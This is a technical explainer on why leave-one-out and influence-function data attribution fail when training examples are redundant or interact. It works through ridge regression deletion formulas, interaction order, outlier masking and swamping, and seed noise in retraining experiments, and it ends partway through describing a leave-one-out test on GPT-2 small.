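# Why leave-one-out data attribution fails when training examples are redundant or interact

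## What leave-one-out and group effects measure

Data attribution is the study of how much each training example, or set of examples, contributed to a trained model's behaviour. A model contains many numbers, called parameters, which a training algorithm sets by reducing the model's errors on the training examples. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) splits attribution into three choices: which behaviour to explain, which units of training data to explain it by, and how to measure the units' influence on it. Most researchers use single examples as the units, though some score tokens (the word fragments a language model reads), groups of examples or whole datasets.

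People trace a model's behavior to its training data for different reasons. An engineer debugging a classifier wants to see the training images behind a wrong prediction. Koh and Liang (2017) had this use in mind in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, along with finding errors in datasets. A team that filters data wants to know which examples to keep. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, imagine 1,000 patients whose medical histories train a model of heart disease, and ask how to compensate each of them. For generative models, Deng and colleagues add copyright and privacy compliance and the diagnosis of invented facts. Attribution can also help audit post-training, the stage after the main training on raw text, in which a developer shapes a language model with instructions, sample answers and ratings. If the model comes out with an unwanted habit,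 the auditor needs to know which examples produced it and whether deleting them would end it.

### The target and the two effects

Each of these uses needs a number to explain, called the target. It can be the loss on one query (a measure of how wrong the model is there), the accuracy on a test set, or the share of answers in which a language model flatters the user. *Generalized Group Data Attribution* (Ley, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) allows any function of the parameters as the target, including fairness measures that do not break down into contributions from single test cases.

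Write D for the full training set and S for any subset of it. Then v(S) is the target's value after training on S alone with the same algorithm. Most training runs involve chance, in the starting parameters and in the order of the examples, so v(S) means the average over runs, as it does in the definitions of Ley and colleagues. The two effects follow:

- Leave-one-out effect of example i: v(D) − v(D∖{i})
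- Group effect of a set G: v(D) − v(D∖G)

Leave-one-out and group effects are both differences between a model trained on all the data and a model trained on all of it except one example or one group. Several papers subtract in the opposite order, which only flips the sign. Leave-one-out is the oldest measure in the field. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, trace it to 1982 work on regression and note the major advantage that a layperson can understand it. Computing it for n examples takes n + 1 training runs.

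Additivity is the assumption that a group effect equals the sum of fixed scores of its members. A set of n examples has 2ⁿ subsets, too many to retrain on, but under additivity n scores are enough to predict the effect of deleting any subset. To find the most influential group of size M, one can rank the examples by score and take the top M. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) gives this convenience as the reason so many practical methods use additive scores, even though these scores discard interactions between examples. Linear datamodels, which fit the scores to the results of retraining on random subsets, make the same assumption, as does the linear datamodeling score, the usual test of attribution methods.

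### The influence function and its sum

Influence functions, a tool from robust statistics, replace the retraining with calculus. Suppose training has found the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss over the n examples, and let f(θ) be the target as a function of the parameters, so that v(D) = f(θ̂). For a single example z,

v(D) − v(D∖{z}) ≈ −(1/n) · ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z, θ̂)

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient ∇ℓ(z, θ̂) is the direction in which changing the parameters would raise the loss on z fastest. It is large for an example the model fits badly and close to zero for one the model already predicts with confidence. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it measures how sharply that loss rises as the parameters move in each direction. Koh and Liang describe its inverse as a measure of the "resistance" of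 the other training points, since z can move the parameters further in directions that barely raise the loss on the other examples. The factor 1/n is the weight of one example in the average, and the minus sign is there because training moves the parameters against the gradient. Together, the sign, the 1/n and the terms to the right of ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ give the shift in the parameters caused by including z. Multiplying by ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ converts that shift into a change in the target.

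The formula relies on two linear approximations, as Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*. The first approximates how the best parameters change as the weight of z falls from 1/n to zero, and the second approximates how the target changes with the parameters. Removing one example out of many thousands is a small change, so both approximations are usually accurate.

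For a group G, the standard method puts the sum of the members' gradients where the single gradient stood:

−(1/n) · ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · Σ ∇ℓ(z, θ̂), summed over z in G

The sum can move outside the product, so the estimate for the group is the sum of the estimates for its members. This works because the same inverse-curvature matrix acts on every member's gradient, as Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Groups Don't Move as One*. The same holds for neural networks. Their Hessian may have no usable inverse, so researchers replace it with a better-behaved approximation of the curvature and add a small constant to the diagonal, but the result is still one fixed matrix for all examples. There is an exception when the target itself depends on the group. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, point out that this is true of the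 loss on the removed examples, so its influence must be calculated separately for every group.

Actually removing G also removes the curvature it contributed, so the remaining examples constrain the parameters less than the fixed matrix H implies. Koh and colleagues study a more accurate estimate, a single Newton step that recomputes the curvature from the remaining data for each group. The gap between this estimate and the plain sum should be large for a set of near-copies, because the copies supply much of the curvature along the direction they share. As Heo and colleagues say, additivity is therefore a consequence of the first-order approximation, not a property of retraining.

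### Two small cases

Two cases small enough to check by hand show why better estimates of the single effects would not solve the problem. Both use exact values of v.

Suppose a behaviour appears (v = 1) whenever the training set contains at least one of k examples, with k at least 2, and is absent (v = 0) otherwise. Removing any one of the k leaves others that still produce the behaviour, so every leave-one-out effect is 0. Removing all k eliminates the behaviour, so the group effect is 1. The examples are fully redundant because each is sufficient for the behaviour but not necessary, and a leave-one-out effect measures only necessity, given the rest of the training set.

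No additive scores can correctly predict the effects of deleting these k examples. Deleting any k − 1 of them changes nothing, so the scores of any k − 1 must add up to 0. Every score must then be 0, so the total cannot be 1, the effect of deleting all k. The Shapley value, Ghorbani and Zou's proposal for fair credit, averages an example's contribution over all the orders in which the data could be added, and it gives each of the k examples 1/k. That is a sensible way to pay people, but it wrongly implies that deleting half the examples would remove half the behaviour, when it would remove none.

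Now suppose that the behaviour needs both of two examples, which is called complementarity. Removing either one ends the behaviour, so each leave-one-out effect is 1 and the sum is 2. Removing both also ends it, so the group effect is 1. A buyer who pays contributors by leave-one-out effect would therefore pay twice for this behaviour, but would pay nothing for a behaviour that redundant examples produce.

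Redundancy of this kind turns up in formal models and in toy experiments. Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, analyse a learner whose data fall into hidden "modes", where one example from a mode is enough to cover it and an uncovered mode carries a fixed cost. As soon as each mode has two members, every leave-one-out value in the pool is exactly zero. In a toy classification problem in *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026), deleting one point from any cluster of two or more left the decision boundary where it was, and only the one point that formed a cluster alone had a non-zero value. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) reports a starker version with a method that classifies by the closest training points. Three points had non-zero leave-one-out values at the start; after the experimenters added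 a copy of every point, none did. (Linear regression is gentler: a duplicate shrinks its twin's effect without wiping it out.)

Training examples can also complement each other in classification. Heo and colleagues work out how two training examples interact in logistic regression with two classes. When the examples have similar features, the sign of the interaction depends on whether their labels agree. Examples with the same label provide overlapping evidence, so the second adds less than the first. If the labels differ, the pair helps locate the boundary between the classes, and its combined benefit is greater than the sum of the two separate benefits.

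### Which way the sum errs

Hammoudeh and Lowd write that the true influence of a coherent group generally exceeds the sum of its members' individual influences, while Heo and colleagues open their paper with near-duplicates for which that sum is too large. Both statements describe the error from redundant data, and they are compatible because they start from different training sets.

The group effect equals the drop from removing the first member, plus the further drop from removing the second once the first is gone, and so on to the last. Leave-one-out instead measures each member's drop while all the other members are still present. When members are redundant, these drops are as small as they can be because every substitute is in place, so their sum is lower than the group effect. Scoring each member by what it would add alone to a set that lacks the whole group gives a sum that is too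 high, because no substitutes are present and each score is as large as it can be. When members are complementary, the leave-one-out sum is too high and the sum of the scores for adding each member alone is too low.

| | Sum of single removals from the full set | Effect of removing the group | Sum of single additions to a set without the group | Effect of adding the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of k examples suffices | 0 | 1 | k | 1 |
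| Both of two examples needed | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

So with redundant data, the sum underestimates the effect of removing the group from the full set, which matters when auditing a finished model. It overestimates the effect of adding the group to a set that lacks it, which matters when choosing new data, because the top of the ranking fills up with examples of the same kind. In Bai and Zhi's model with ten equal modes and a budget of ten examples, selecting by scores that depend only on the example amounts to a random draw, which covers about 6.5 modes on average in a large pool. A method that rechecks after each pick covers all ten. In their experiments, Shapley scores covered 6.0 modes and the rechecking method covered 9.7.

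The rule needs a qualification when the target is a loss. Koh and colleagues found that influence sums underestimated the effect of removing coherent groups, except where removal lowered the test loss. Heo and colleagues' analysis explains this exception, because their correction to the sum is never negative when the loss curves upwards around the trained parameters. If removing the group raises the loss, the correction adds to the predicted rise, so the plain sum was too small. If removing it lowers the loss, as with a batch of similar mislabelled examples, the correction reduces the predicted fall, so the plain sum overestimated it. Hammoudeh and Lowd's inequality therefore tends to hold for coherent groups but not always, and it fails for the pair of examples that are both necessary.

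### Four reasons for an effect near zero

A leave-one-out effect near zero is the most common result in a large training set, and it can come from irrelevance, redundancy, cancellation or seed noise.

A training example can have a leave-one-out effect of zero because it is irrelevant, as most people assume, or because other examples make it redundant. Ghorbani and Zou define irrelevance precisely: an example deserves zero value if adding it to *any* subset of the remaining data leaves performance unchanged. Leave-one-out tests only the subset that contains all the remaining data. A redundant example can have no effect there and still change performance when added to thousands of smaller subsets. Distinguishing redundancy from irrelevance requires removing the suspected substitutes as well. An audit therefore cannot clear a dataset just because removing examples one at a time had no effect.

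Effects can also cancel without violating additivity. If one example raises the target by 0.3, another lowers it by 0.3, and the two do not interact, the group effect and the sum of the individual effects are both 0, even though each example has a strong effect. Choi and colleagues note that a near-zero group estimate may mean that the members all have weak effects or that large effects oppose each other. A single example's effects can cancel only within the target. When the target is an average over many queries, an example that helps on half of them and hurts on the other half can score zero overall. Measuring its effect on each query separately reveals its influence.

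Seed noise, the variation in the target between training runs on the same data, hides real effects. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) define influence as the difference in the probability of a correct prediction with and without a training example, taken over the randomness of training. Estimating this for all n examples with standard deviation σ takes on the order of n/σ² runs, or about five million for 50,000 examples and a σ of 0.1. They mention an earlier search that failed to find individual influential examples in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Their own method did find such examples there.

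Smaller experiments show why effects need to be averaged over many training runs. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) compares the outputs of a small network trained on data about concrete with and without single examples. The outputs varied so much from run to run that predicted and measured effects had a correlation close to 0. Averaging over a very large number of runs revealed a difference in the means, which the attribution method had captured. In *LoRIF* (2026), testing the removal of just 50 examples from a training set of 1,024 text sequences took 2,550 runs, even though each pair of runs used the same starting parameters and data order. Ley and colleagues doubt that such tests make sense at full scale, since removing one example out of billions is unlikely to have a statistically detectable effect.

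Redundancy makes the noise problem worse. The number of runs needed to detect an effect grows with the inverse square of its size, so if near-copies cut an example's leave-one-out effect to a tenth of its former size, detecting it against the same noise takes a hundred times as many runs.

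## What exact calculation shows about duplicates and substitutes

In a neural network, leave-one-out effects may fail to add up to a group effect because of noise or a poor approximation. Linear regression rules out both causes, because a formula gives the exact result of deleting any group. Ridge regression is linear regression that penalises large weights by minimising the squared errors on the training examples plus λ times the sum of the squared weights.

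Suppose a feature x occurs in only ten training examples, all identical, with x = 1, every other feature 0 and label y = 1. No other example affects the feature's weight w, so with penalty λ = 1, training minimises 10(1 − w)² + w², which gives w = 10/11. With c copies, w = c/(c + 1). The target is w, which is also the model's prediction for a query with x = 1 and every other feature 0.

| Copies in the training set | Weight | Drop from removing one more copy |
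|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.009 |
| 9 | 0.900 | 0.011 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.033 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0 | 0 | |

Removing one copy lowers the weight by 0.0091, and removing all ten lowers it by 0.909. The ten leave-one-out effects sum to 0.091, exactly a tenth of the group effect. The influence function assigns 0.0083 to each copy, so its sum is 0.083, an eleventh of the group effect. Deleting nine of the ten copies lowers the weight by less than half, and deleting the last copy removes the remaining 0.5.

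The shortfall is larger when the target is a loss, as it often is in practice. On a query with x = 1 and y = 1, the squared error is 0.008 with all ten copies in the training set, 0.010 with nine and 1 with none. The ten leave-one-out effects on this loss sum to 1.75% of the group effect, and the influence estimates sum to about 1.5%.

### Leverage and the exact deletion formula

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, give the exact effect of deleting any group in least squares, and they note that their results extend to ridge regression. Let X hold the features of the training examples, one row each, and let X_G hold the rows of the group G. Let e_G be the model's errors on the group (label minus prediction) before the deletion, and let the target be the prediction for a query x_q. With N = XᵀX + λI,

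v(D) − v(D∖G) = x_qᵀ · N⁻¹ · X_Gᵀ · (I − M_G)⁻¹ · e_G, where M_G = X_G · N⁻¹ · X_Gᵀ

Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary least squares. Without the factor (I − M_G)⁻¹, the right-hand side would be the influence-function sum. The factor converts the original model's errors on the group into the refitted model's errors on the same examples. In the ridge example, N is 11 for the feature in question. The influence function, leave-one-out and the exact formula differ there only in the error they use for each copy.

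| Calculation | Error on each copy | Total for ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 1/11, with all ten copies in training | 10 × 1/11 × 1/11 = 0.083 |
| Leave-one-out | 1/10, with the other nine copies in training | 10 × 1/11 × 1/10 = 0.091 |
| Exact group removal | 1, with no copies in training | 10 × 1/11 × 1 = 0.909 |

A model trained on ten copies of an example fits all of them well. Each copy then looks unimportant because its remaining error is small, but the error is small only because there are ten copies.

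The diagonal entry h_i of M_G is the leverage of example i, which is how much the model's prediction for i rises when the label of i rises by one unit. Leverage lies between 0 and 1. The off-diagonal entry h_ij is the cross-leverage of group members i and j, which is how much the prediction for i changes when the label of j rises by one unit. All of these entries are 1/11 in the ridge example.

For a single example the formula reduces to

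v(D) − v(D∖{i}) = x_qᵀ · N⁻¹ · x_i · e_i / (1 − h_i)

The influence function omits the division by 1 − h_i, so it underestimates the effect of removing any single example, most of all for examples with high leverage. It can therefore rank the wrong example first. Hu and colleagues show a small dataset in which one point has the highest influence score, but the point with the highest leverage ranks first under the exact calculation.

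For c identical copies with leverage h each, Hu and colleagues prove that

(effect of removing all c copies) / (effect of removing one copy) = c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

With c = 10 and h = 1/11, this is 10 × (10/11) / (1/11) = 100, which matches 0.909 divided by 0.0091. If the effects were additive, the ratio would be 10.

The ratio has no upper limit. The leverage h of each of c identical copies is always below 1/c, but as it approaches 1/c, the denominator 1 − ch approaches zero. In the ridge example, lowering the penalty λ to 0.1 raises the ratio to 910, and lowering it to 0.01 raises the ratio to 9,010. As λ approaches zero, the model fits the label almost perfectly from any one copy, so the leave-one-out effect vanishes while the group effect approaches 1. This limit is the earlier case in which any one of k examples suffices. Adding copies also raises the ratio. At λ = 1 it equals c², so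 the group effect of a hundred copies would be 10,000 times the effect of one.

The ratio does not depend on the query or the labels, so leave-one-out underestimates the copies' joint effect by the same factor for every prediction they affect.

Duplicates cause a large error only when they have high collective leverage, ch, which measures how much of the evidence about the feature comes from them. If the training set also has 990 other examples with x = 1 and various labels, each copy's leverage falls to 1/1001 and the ratio becomes 10.09, so summing the ten copies' single effects is accurate to within 1%. For identical copies, the influence-function sum recovers exactly the fraction 1 − ch of the group effect, which is 99% when the copies are ten among a thousand examples with the feature and 9% when they are the only ones.

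Leave-one-out also underestimates the combined effect of near-copies. For ten examples with a leverage of 0.09 each, equal errors and equal pull on the query, the leave-one-out sum recovers 11% of the group effect if the examples are identical. It recovers 20% if the cross-leverage of each pair is 90% of the leverage, and 55% if it is 50%. The sum is exact only when the cross-leverage is zero. Searching a dataset for literal duplicates would therefore miss many groups whose effects leave-one-out underestimates.

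### Amplification and cancellation

With just two examples, the deletion formula becomes simple enough to show each way in which additivity can fail. Write E_i for the leave-one-out effect of example i, and q_i for the amount by which the target rises when the label of i rises by one unit. Hu and colleagues' formula for removing i and j together is then

E_ij = [ (1 − h_i)(1 − h_j)(E_i + E_j) + h_ij(q_i·e_j + q_j·e_i) ] / [ (1 − h_i)(1 − h_j) − h_ij² ]

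If the cross-leverage h_ij is zero, the expression reduces to E_i + E_j, so additivity holds exactly. A non-zero h_ij, whether positive or negative, reduces the denominator. It also adds two cross terms to the numerator, which can be positive or negative.

Hu and colleagues call a group effect well above the sum of the single effects amplification. It comes mainly from the smaller denominator. Two copies with a leverage of 0.4 each also have a cross-leverage of 0.4, so the denominator falls from 0.36 to 0.20. The cross terms have the same sign as the single effects here and increase the total further. The effect of removing the pair is three times the sum of the single effects, which is how redundancy appears in least squares.

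Cancellation happens when the cross terms oppose the single effects strongly enough that removing the whole group changes the target less than removing part of it. This can happen with a straight line fitted to twenty points. Suppose one point is at the far left and one at the far right, both well above the line, and the target is the prediction just right of the centre. Raising the label at one end lowers the line at the other, so the cross-leverage is negative. The points can be positioned so that each end has a leverage of 0.4 and the pair has a cross-leverage of −0.3. If the labels are scaled so that removing only the right-hand point lowers the prediction by 1.0, removing only the left-hand point lowers it by 0.1.

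Removing both points lowers the prediction by only 0.73. With both present, their upward pulls balance and the line stays level. Removing the right-hand point tilts the line, which lowers the prediction a lot. Removing the left-hand point as well levels the line again and reverses about a quarter of that drop.

This can't be predicted from the single effects, which are both positive. Someone who wanted the largest drop from removing at most two points would add the two scores, expect a drop of 1.1, and get a smaller drop than from removing one point. The effect of the left-hand point changes sign once the right-hand point is gone. In the simpler kind of cancellation, one example raises the target, another lowers it, and the individual scores show both effects.

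Both q_i and q_j depend on the query, while the denominator depends only on the features of the training data. A pair of examples can therefore cancel for one of the same model's predictions and reinforce each other for another.

### The influence function as the first term of a series

The factor (I − M_G)⁻¹ in the deletion formula equals an infinite sum, just as 1/(1 − r) equals 1 + r + r² + … for a number r between 0 and 1:

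(I − M_G)⁻¹ = I + M_G + M_G² + M_G³ + …

Hu and colleagues show that the influence function keeps the first term of the series, I, and drops the rest. Influence functions come from slightly reducing the weight of the group's examples and extrapolating in a straight line to zero weight. Hu and colleagues also prove that refining this extrapolation in the usual way, by including higher derivatives, gives the remaining terms of the series. The second derivative adds the term M_G, the third adds M_G², and so on.

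The influence function uses the errors the model makes while the group is in the training set. Removing the group increases those errors, and M_G·e_G is a first estimate of the increase. The larger errors imply a larger shift in the weights, which increases the errors again. The later terms add these further increases.

For identical copies, each term is ch times the one before it. In the ridge example ch is 10/11, so the terms shrink very slowly.

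| Terms kept | Share of the true group effect |
|---|---|
| 1 (influence function) | 9% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 5 | 38% |
| 10 | 61% |
| 25 | 91% |

After m terms the missing share is (10/11)ᵐ, which first falls below a tenth at m = 25. Second-order estimators, which keep two terms, would still miss about five sixths of the effect. For the ten copies among a thousand examples with the same feature, each term is about a hundredth of the one before, so the first is enough. In general, the series converges more slowly the closer the largest eigenvalue of M_G (the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector) is to 1. This eigenvalue is close to 1 when the group provides nearly all the evidence about some direction in feature space.

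Summing exact leave-one-out effects is a different approximation, which keeps all powers of the leverages on the diagonal of M_G but sets the cross-leverages to zero. Using exact single effects improves the estimate only from an eleventh of the true effect to a tenth, because the copies' own leverages are small and nearly all the error comes from the terms that link one copy to another.

The series describes a prediction, which changes in proportion to the weights. Some other targets introduce an additional error. Hu and colleagues point out that training has already minimised the training loss, so its gradient at the trained weights is zero. The influence function therefore gives every example a score of zero for this target, however much the loss would change after a deletion.

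### Interaction order

Least squares shows how far additivity can fail, but its formulas depend on the details of one kind of model. A more general description starts from v(S) alone. Let z_i be 1 if example i is in the training set and 0 if it is not. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, build on the fact that every v(S) has exactly one expansion of the form

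v(S) = a_∅ + Σ a_i·z_i + Σ a_ij·z_i·z_j + Σ a_ijk·z_i·z_j·z_k + …

The sums run over single examples, pairs, triples and so on, and z_i can also stand for a whole group or data source. The constant a_∅ is the value with no training data, a_i is v({i}) − v(∅), and a_ij is v({i,j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅). Each larger subset determines one more coefficient in the same way, so there is one coefficient per subset, and only these coefficients reproduce v.

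The interaction order of v is the size of the largest product with a non-zero coefficient. An additive v has order 1 at most. If a behaviour needs all of k examples, then v is the single product z_1·z_2·…·z_k, which has order k. If any one of k examples suffices, then v is 1 − (1 − z_1)(1 − z_2)…(1 − z_k), since the behaviour is absent only when every example is missing. For three substitutes this multiplies out to

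v = z_1 + z_2 + z_3 − z_1·z_2 − z_1·z_3 − z_2·z_3 + z_1·z_2·z_3

Perfect substitutes therefore have order k as well, with every smaller product present too.

High-order interactions are a practical problem for an auditor who starts from the finished model and removes examples. The natural first repair for additive scores is to add a correction for each pair, equal to the effect of removing both examples minus the sum of their single effects. This fixes the error for two substitutes but not for three. With three, removing any one or two changes nothing, so every single effect and every pairwise correction is zero, and the first non-zero quantity is the joint difference for the triple. In general, with k substitutes, all joint differences of order below k around the full training set are zero.

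Testing triples takes far more computation than testing pairs. A training set of 10,000 examples has about 50 million pairs and 167 billion triples, and the results for singles and pairs don't show which triples to test. The same three substitutes would be easy to find by starting with no training data and adding examples. Every pair among them would then have an interaction of −1, because the second example adds nothing once the first is included.

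Ridge regression is a less extreme case because the single effects are small but not zero. The ten copies form a function of order 10, so we can split the group effect of 10/11 by order. The ten single effects sum to 1/11. The corrections for the 45 pairs add another 1/11, as do those for the 120 triples and for each higher order, up to the one joint difference for all ten. Adding the pair corrections to the single effects would therefore recover 20% of the group effect, and adding the triple corrections would bring this to 30%. Because every order contributes the same amount, there is no natural point at which to stop.

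Real behaviours may combine substitutes with complements. Answering a question might take two facts, each of which appears in several documents. Proposition 4 of Heidari and colleagues covers this case. A query needs at least one source from each of k separate sets of alternatives, G_1 to G_k, and the model answers correctly exactly when the training data meet this condition. Then

v(S) = Π_h [ 1 − Π_{j in G_h} (1 − z_j) ]

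and the interaction order is |G_1| + |G_2| + … + |G_k|, the total number of sources. The proof takes one step. Each bracket contains the product of all the sources in its set, with a coefficient of 1 or −1. No source belongs to two sets, so multiplying the brackets gives a product of all the sources, and no other term can cancel it.

Suppose correct answers require two facts, and each fact has two sources. Removing any single source has no effect. Removing both sources of one fact eliminates the correct answers, which is an effect of 1, and removing all four sources has the same effect. Adding the effects of removing each source alone gives 0, which is too low. Adding the effects of removing each fact's pair of sources gives 2, which is too high. Whether the sum is too low or too high depends on how the auditor groups the data, because sources are redundant within a fact and complementary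 between facts.

The function v can have a high order and still be simple. The second part of Proposition 4 shows that one can calculate v with a chain of matrices, one for each source and none larger than 2 × 2, if the alternative sources for each fact are adjacent in the chain. Going through the sources in order, one only has to remember whether all earlier facts have a source and whether the current fact has one yet. This description grows in proportion to the number of sources, while a full list of coefficients could double with each added source. High-order interactions can therefore be learnable from far fewer than 2ⁿ training runs if they have this kind of simple structure.

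Averaging over queries can cancel interactions between sources, so an average accuracy can look closer to additive than the individual answers do. Suppose one query needs at least one of sources 1, 2 and 3, and another needs source 3 together with either source 1 or source 2. Each query has order 3, but their triple products have opposite signs and cancel when the queries are added. The sum is z_1 + z_2 + z_3 − z_1·z_2, which has order 2. In their general theorem, Heidari and colleagues show that the order of a weighted sum of such queries is at most the largest order among them, and equals it only if the highest terms do not cancel.

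### Masking and swamping

Statisticians met the same problem decades ago when looking for outliers, observations that do not follow the pattern of the rest. Many of their standard tools delete one observation at a time. Cook's distance, for example, measures how far all the fitted values move when one observation is removed. Roberts, Zheng and Martin, in *An adaptive, automatic multiple-case deletion technique for detecting influence in regression*, describe two ways such tools fail. In masking, an observation's influence shows only after one or more others are deleted. In swamping, a diagnostic flags an ordinary observation because unusual ones have distorted the model. *Outliagnostics* (2019) defines both for a pair of points. Deleting the first point reveals the second as an outlier if the second was masked, and makes it look normal if it was swamped.

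Both failures occur because outliers pull the fitted line towards themselves, as *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference* (2026) illustrates with simulated data. The outliers' errors then look small, while those of regular observations look large.

Leverage does not reveal such a group either. *A Fast Algorithm for Robust Regression with Penalised Trimmed Squares* (2009) cites Peña and Yohai's observation that points far out in the same direction can each have a small leverage and an error close to zero, although their collective leverage is high. Hu and colleagues' bound limits the leverage of ten identical points to 0.1 each. The ten copies in the ridge example each have a leverage of 0.09 and an error of 0.09, yet together they determine the weight.

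Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, separate the error of the influence function from the error of adding up single effects. They draw 1,000 points around a line with a slope of −1 and add one point at x = y = 1,000,000, which changes the fitted slope from almost −1 to almost 1. The influence function ranks an ordinary point above this outlier because the fitted line passes so close to the outlier that the outlier's residual is almost zero. Computing exact leave-one-out effects identifies the outlier.

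Exact leave-one-out also fails when a second outlier sits beside the first. Huang and colleagues prove this for a line through the origin with one outlier at (λ, λ) and another at (λ, λ + c), where λ now stands for distance and c for a fixed gap. As λ grows, the sum of the outliers' exact single effects tends to zero, but the effect of removing both tends to 1 minus the slope of the remaining data, which can be any size. Removing only one outlier barely moves the line because the other keeps it in place. In the deletion formula, each outlier has a leverage close to one half, and their collective leverage is close to 1.

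Huang and colleagues also test a less extreme arrangement, with 1,000 points centred on x = 0 and a cluster of ten centred on x = 25. The slope is about −1 within each group, but because the cluster lies higher up, the line through all the data has a slope of 0.52. Deleting the cluster, 1% of the data, changes the slope to −0.99. The researchers used the influence function and exact leave-one-out to choose the ten points whose removal would lower the slope most. Both methods selected a mixture of cluster points and ordinary points, and both correctly predicted that the slope would stay positive after the selected points were deleted. The cluster points they missed are a case of masking, and the ordinary points they selected fit the definition of swamping.

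The obvious remedy is to delete groups, but according to lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, there are too many to check every one. Statisticians have therefore looked for shortcuts. *Multiple Influential Point Detection in High-Dimensional Spaces* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2016) combines two group-deletion statistics, one effective against masking and the other against swamping. Another old method, refitting after each single deletion, found exactly the ten cluster points in Huang and colleagues' test.

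Outlier detection and data attribution have different aims, however. Hu and colleagues note that a point is an outlier regardless of what one wants to predict, while its influence is always on a particular target. Examples that mask each other in attribution also need not be unusual or wrong. The ten copies in the ridge example could all be correct, in which case there would be no reason to flag them as bad data.

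### From least squares to neural networks

The deletion formula assumes that removing examples leaves the features of the others unchanged. This holds in linear regression, where the features are part of the data. But a neural network learns its features, so removing a group can change them as well as the weights on them, and leverages computed from the trained network do not include that change. Least squares also has a single best solution for each training set if the features are not degenerate. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a neural network generally does not, and in their test on a small network they averaged over five training runs. The factor of 100 in the ridge example therefore does not carry over to a language model, where the factor could be larger or smaller and amplification may not be the main interaction.

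The expansion of v(S) applies to neural networks without any such assumption, provided v(S) is an average over training runs. It shows that the coefficients exist but not how large they are, so a network's v(S) could have interactions of every order that are all too small to matter.

Proposition 4 does predict size, but only by assuming that a model answers correctly exactly when each fact has a source in the training data. Heidari and colleagues call this setting stylised and say that ordinary text classification need not have this structure. A real network might need several mentions of a fact before it can use that fact, and further mentions might make its answers more reliable. Its accuracy would then rise gradually with the number of sources, as the weight does in the ridge example, and single removals would have small effects that enough training runs could detect. To find out how many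 examples in a real training set can substitute for one another, researchers have to remove examples and retrain.

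## Retraining without a single example

A training example may matter even if retraining a neural network without it changes almost nothing, because redundancy or seed noise could be hiding its influence. Training more models solves only the noise problem, so an experimenter needs to know which of the two is responsible.

### How many runs a small effect takes

Suppose that ten near-copies of a document together raise the target by 0.5, but removing one of them lowers it by only 0.005, the same ratio of 100 to 1 as in the ridge example. Suppose also that the target varies between runs on the same data with a standard deviation σ of 0.05. An experimenter trains m models on the full data and m models without one copy, then compares the two averages. The difference between the averages has a standard error of σ·√(2/m). For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size δ at the 5% significance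 level, δ has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which gives

m ≈ 15.7 · (σ/δ)²

For the single copy, σ/δ is 10, so each arm needs about 1,600 runs. For all ten copies, σ/δ is 0.1 and the formula gives less than one run. Estimating the noise still takes more than one run, but three per arm are plenty.

Screening a whole training set is even harder. Testing 10,000 irrelevant examples at the 5% level would produce about 500 false positives, and a threshold strict enough to prevent nearly all of them would require almost four times as much compute per example. Part of σ may come from evaluating each model on too few questions. A longer test can reduce that part but not the rest, which comes from training.

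### Averaging over seeds

Several researchers had reported that influence functions cannot predict the results of leave-one-out retraining. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* disagrees, arguing that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". Its evidence is the experiment on concrete data, in which a network with three hidden layers of 128 units learned to predict a property of concrete from eight inputs. The paper predicted the effect of each removal by differentiating through every step of training.

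The correlation between predicted and measured effects was near 0 for single runs. It rose as the researchers averaged over more seeds, approaching 0.9 with several hundred per training set. They drew the seeds for the full and reduced training sets independently, so the improvement came from averaging alone.

This is good evidence that noise was hiding a real signal, although it comes from one small network and one fixed query. It doesn't resolve the problem of redundancy, because a correlation doesn't measure the size of the effects. An attribution method could correctly rank the effects of removing each example alone, even if the separate effects of removing ten copies added up to only a tenth of the effect of removing all ten together.

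Averaging over more runs cannot close that gap. As the number of runs grows, the difference between the averages converges to the true leave-one-out effect, which is small if the example has substitutes. The shortfall in the ridge example arises without any seed noise. In a neural network with the same kind of redundancy, more runs would only estimate the small effect more precisely.

Averaging over seeds also discards information. In a toy regression problem from the same researchers, removing one example barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary far more between runs. They also ranked random subsets of the concrete data by how much training without them changed the average and the variance. The top tenths of the two rankings shared only 8% of their members, roughly what chance would give. An example can therefore have a leave-one-out effect near zero on an average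 and still affect how reliably a behaviour appears.

### Pairing the runs

Besides running more seeds, an experimenter can reduce the noise by pairing each model trained on the full data with one trained without the example, using the same starting parameters and the same order of examples. Much of the variation is then common to both models and cancels in the subtraction. Pairing leaves the expected effect unchanged, but with a correlation ρ between partners, it multiplies the variance of the difference by 1 − ρ, and the number of runs needed falls in proportion. At ρ = 0.9, detecting the single copy would take about 160 pairs instead of 1,600.

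*LoRIF*, a paper on making influence functions more efficient for large models, includes a leave-one-out test that compares models trained from the same seed with and without a given sequence. The researchers trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on 1,024 sequences of Wikipedia text. They picked 50 sequences to remove at random before computing any scores. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all the sequences and one without each chosen sequence, for a total of 2,550 runs.

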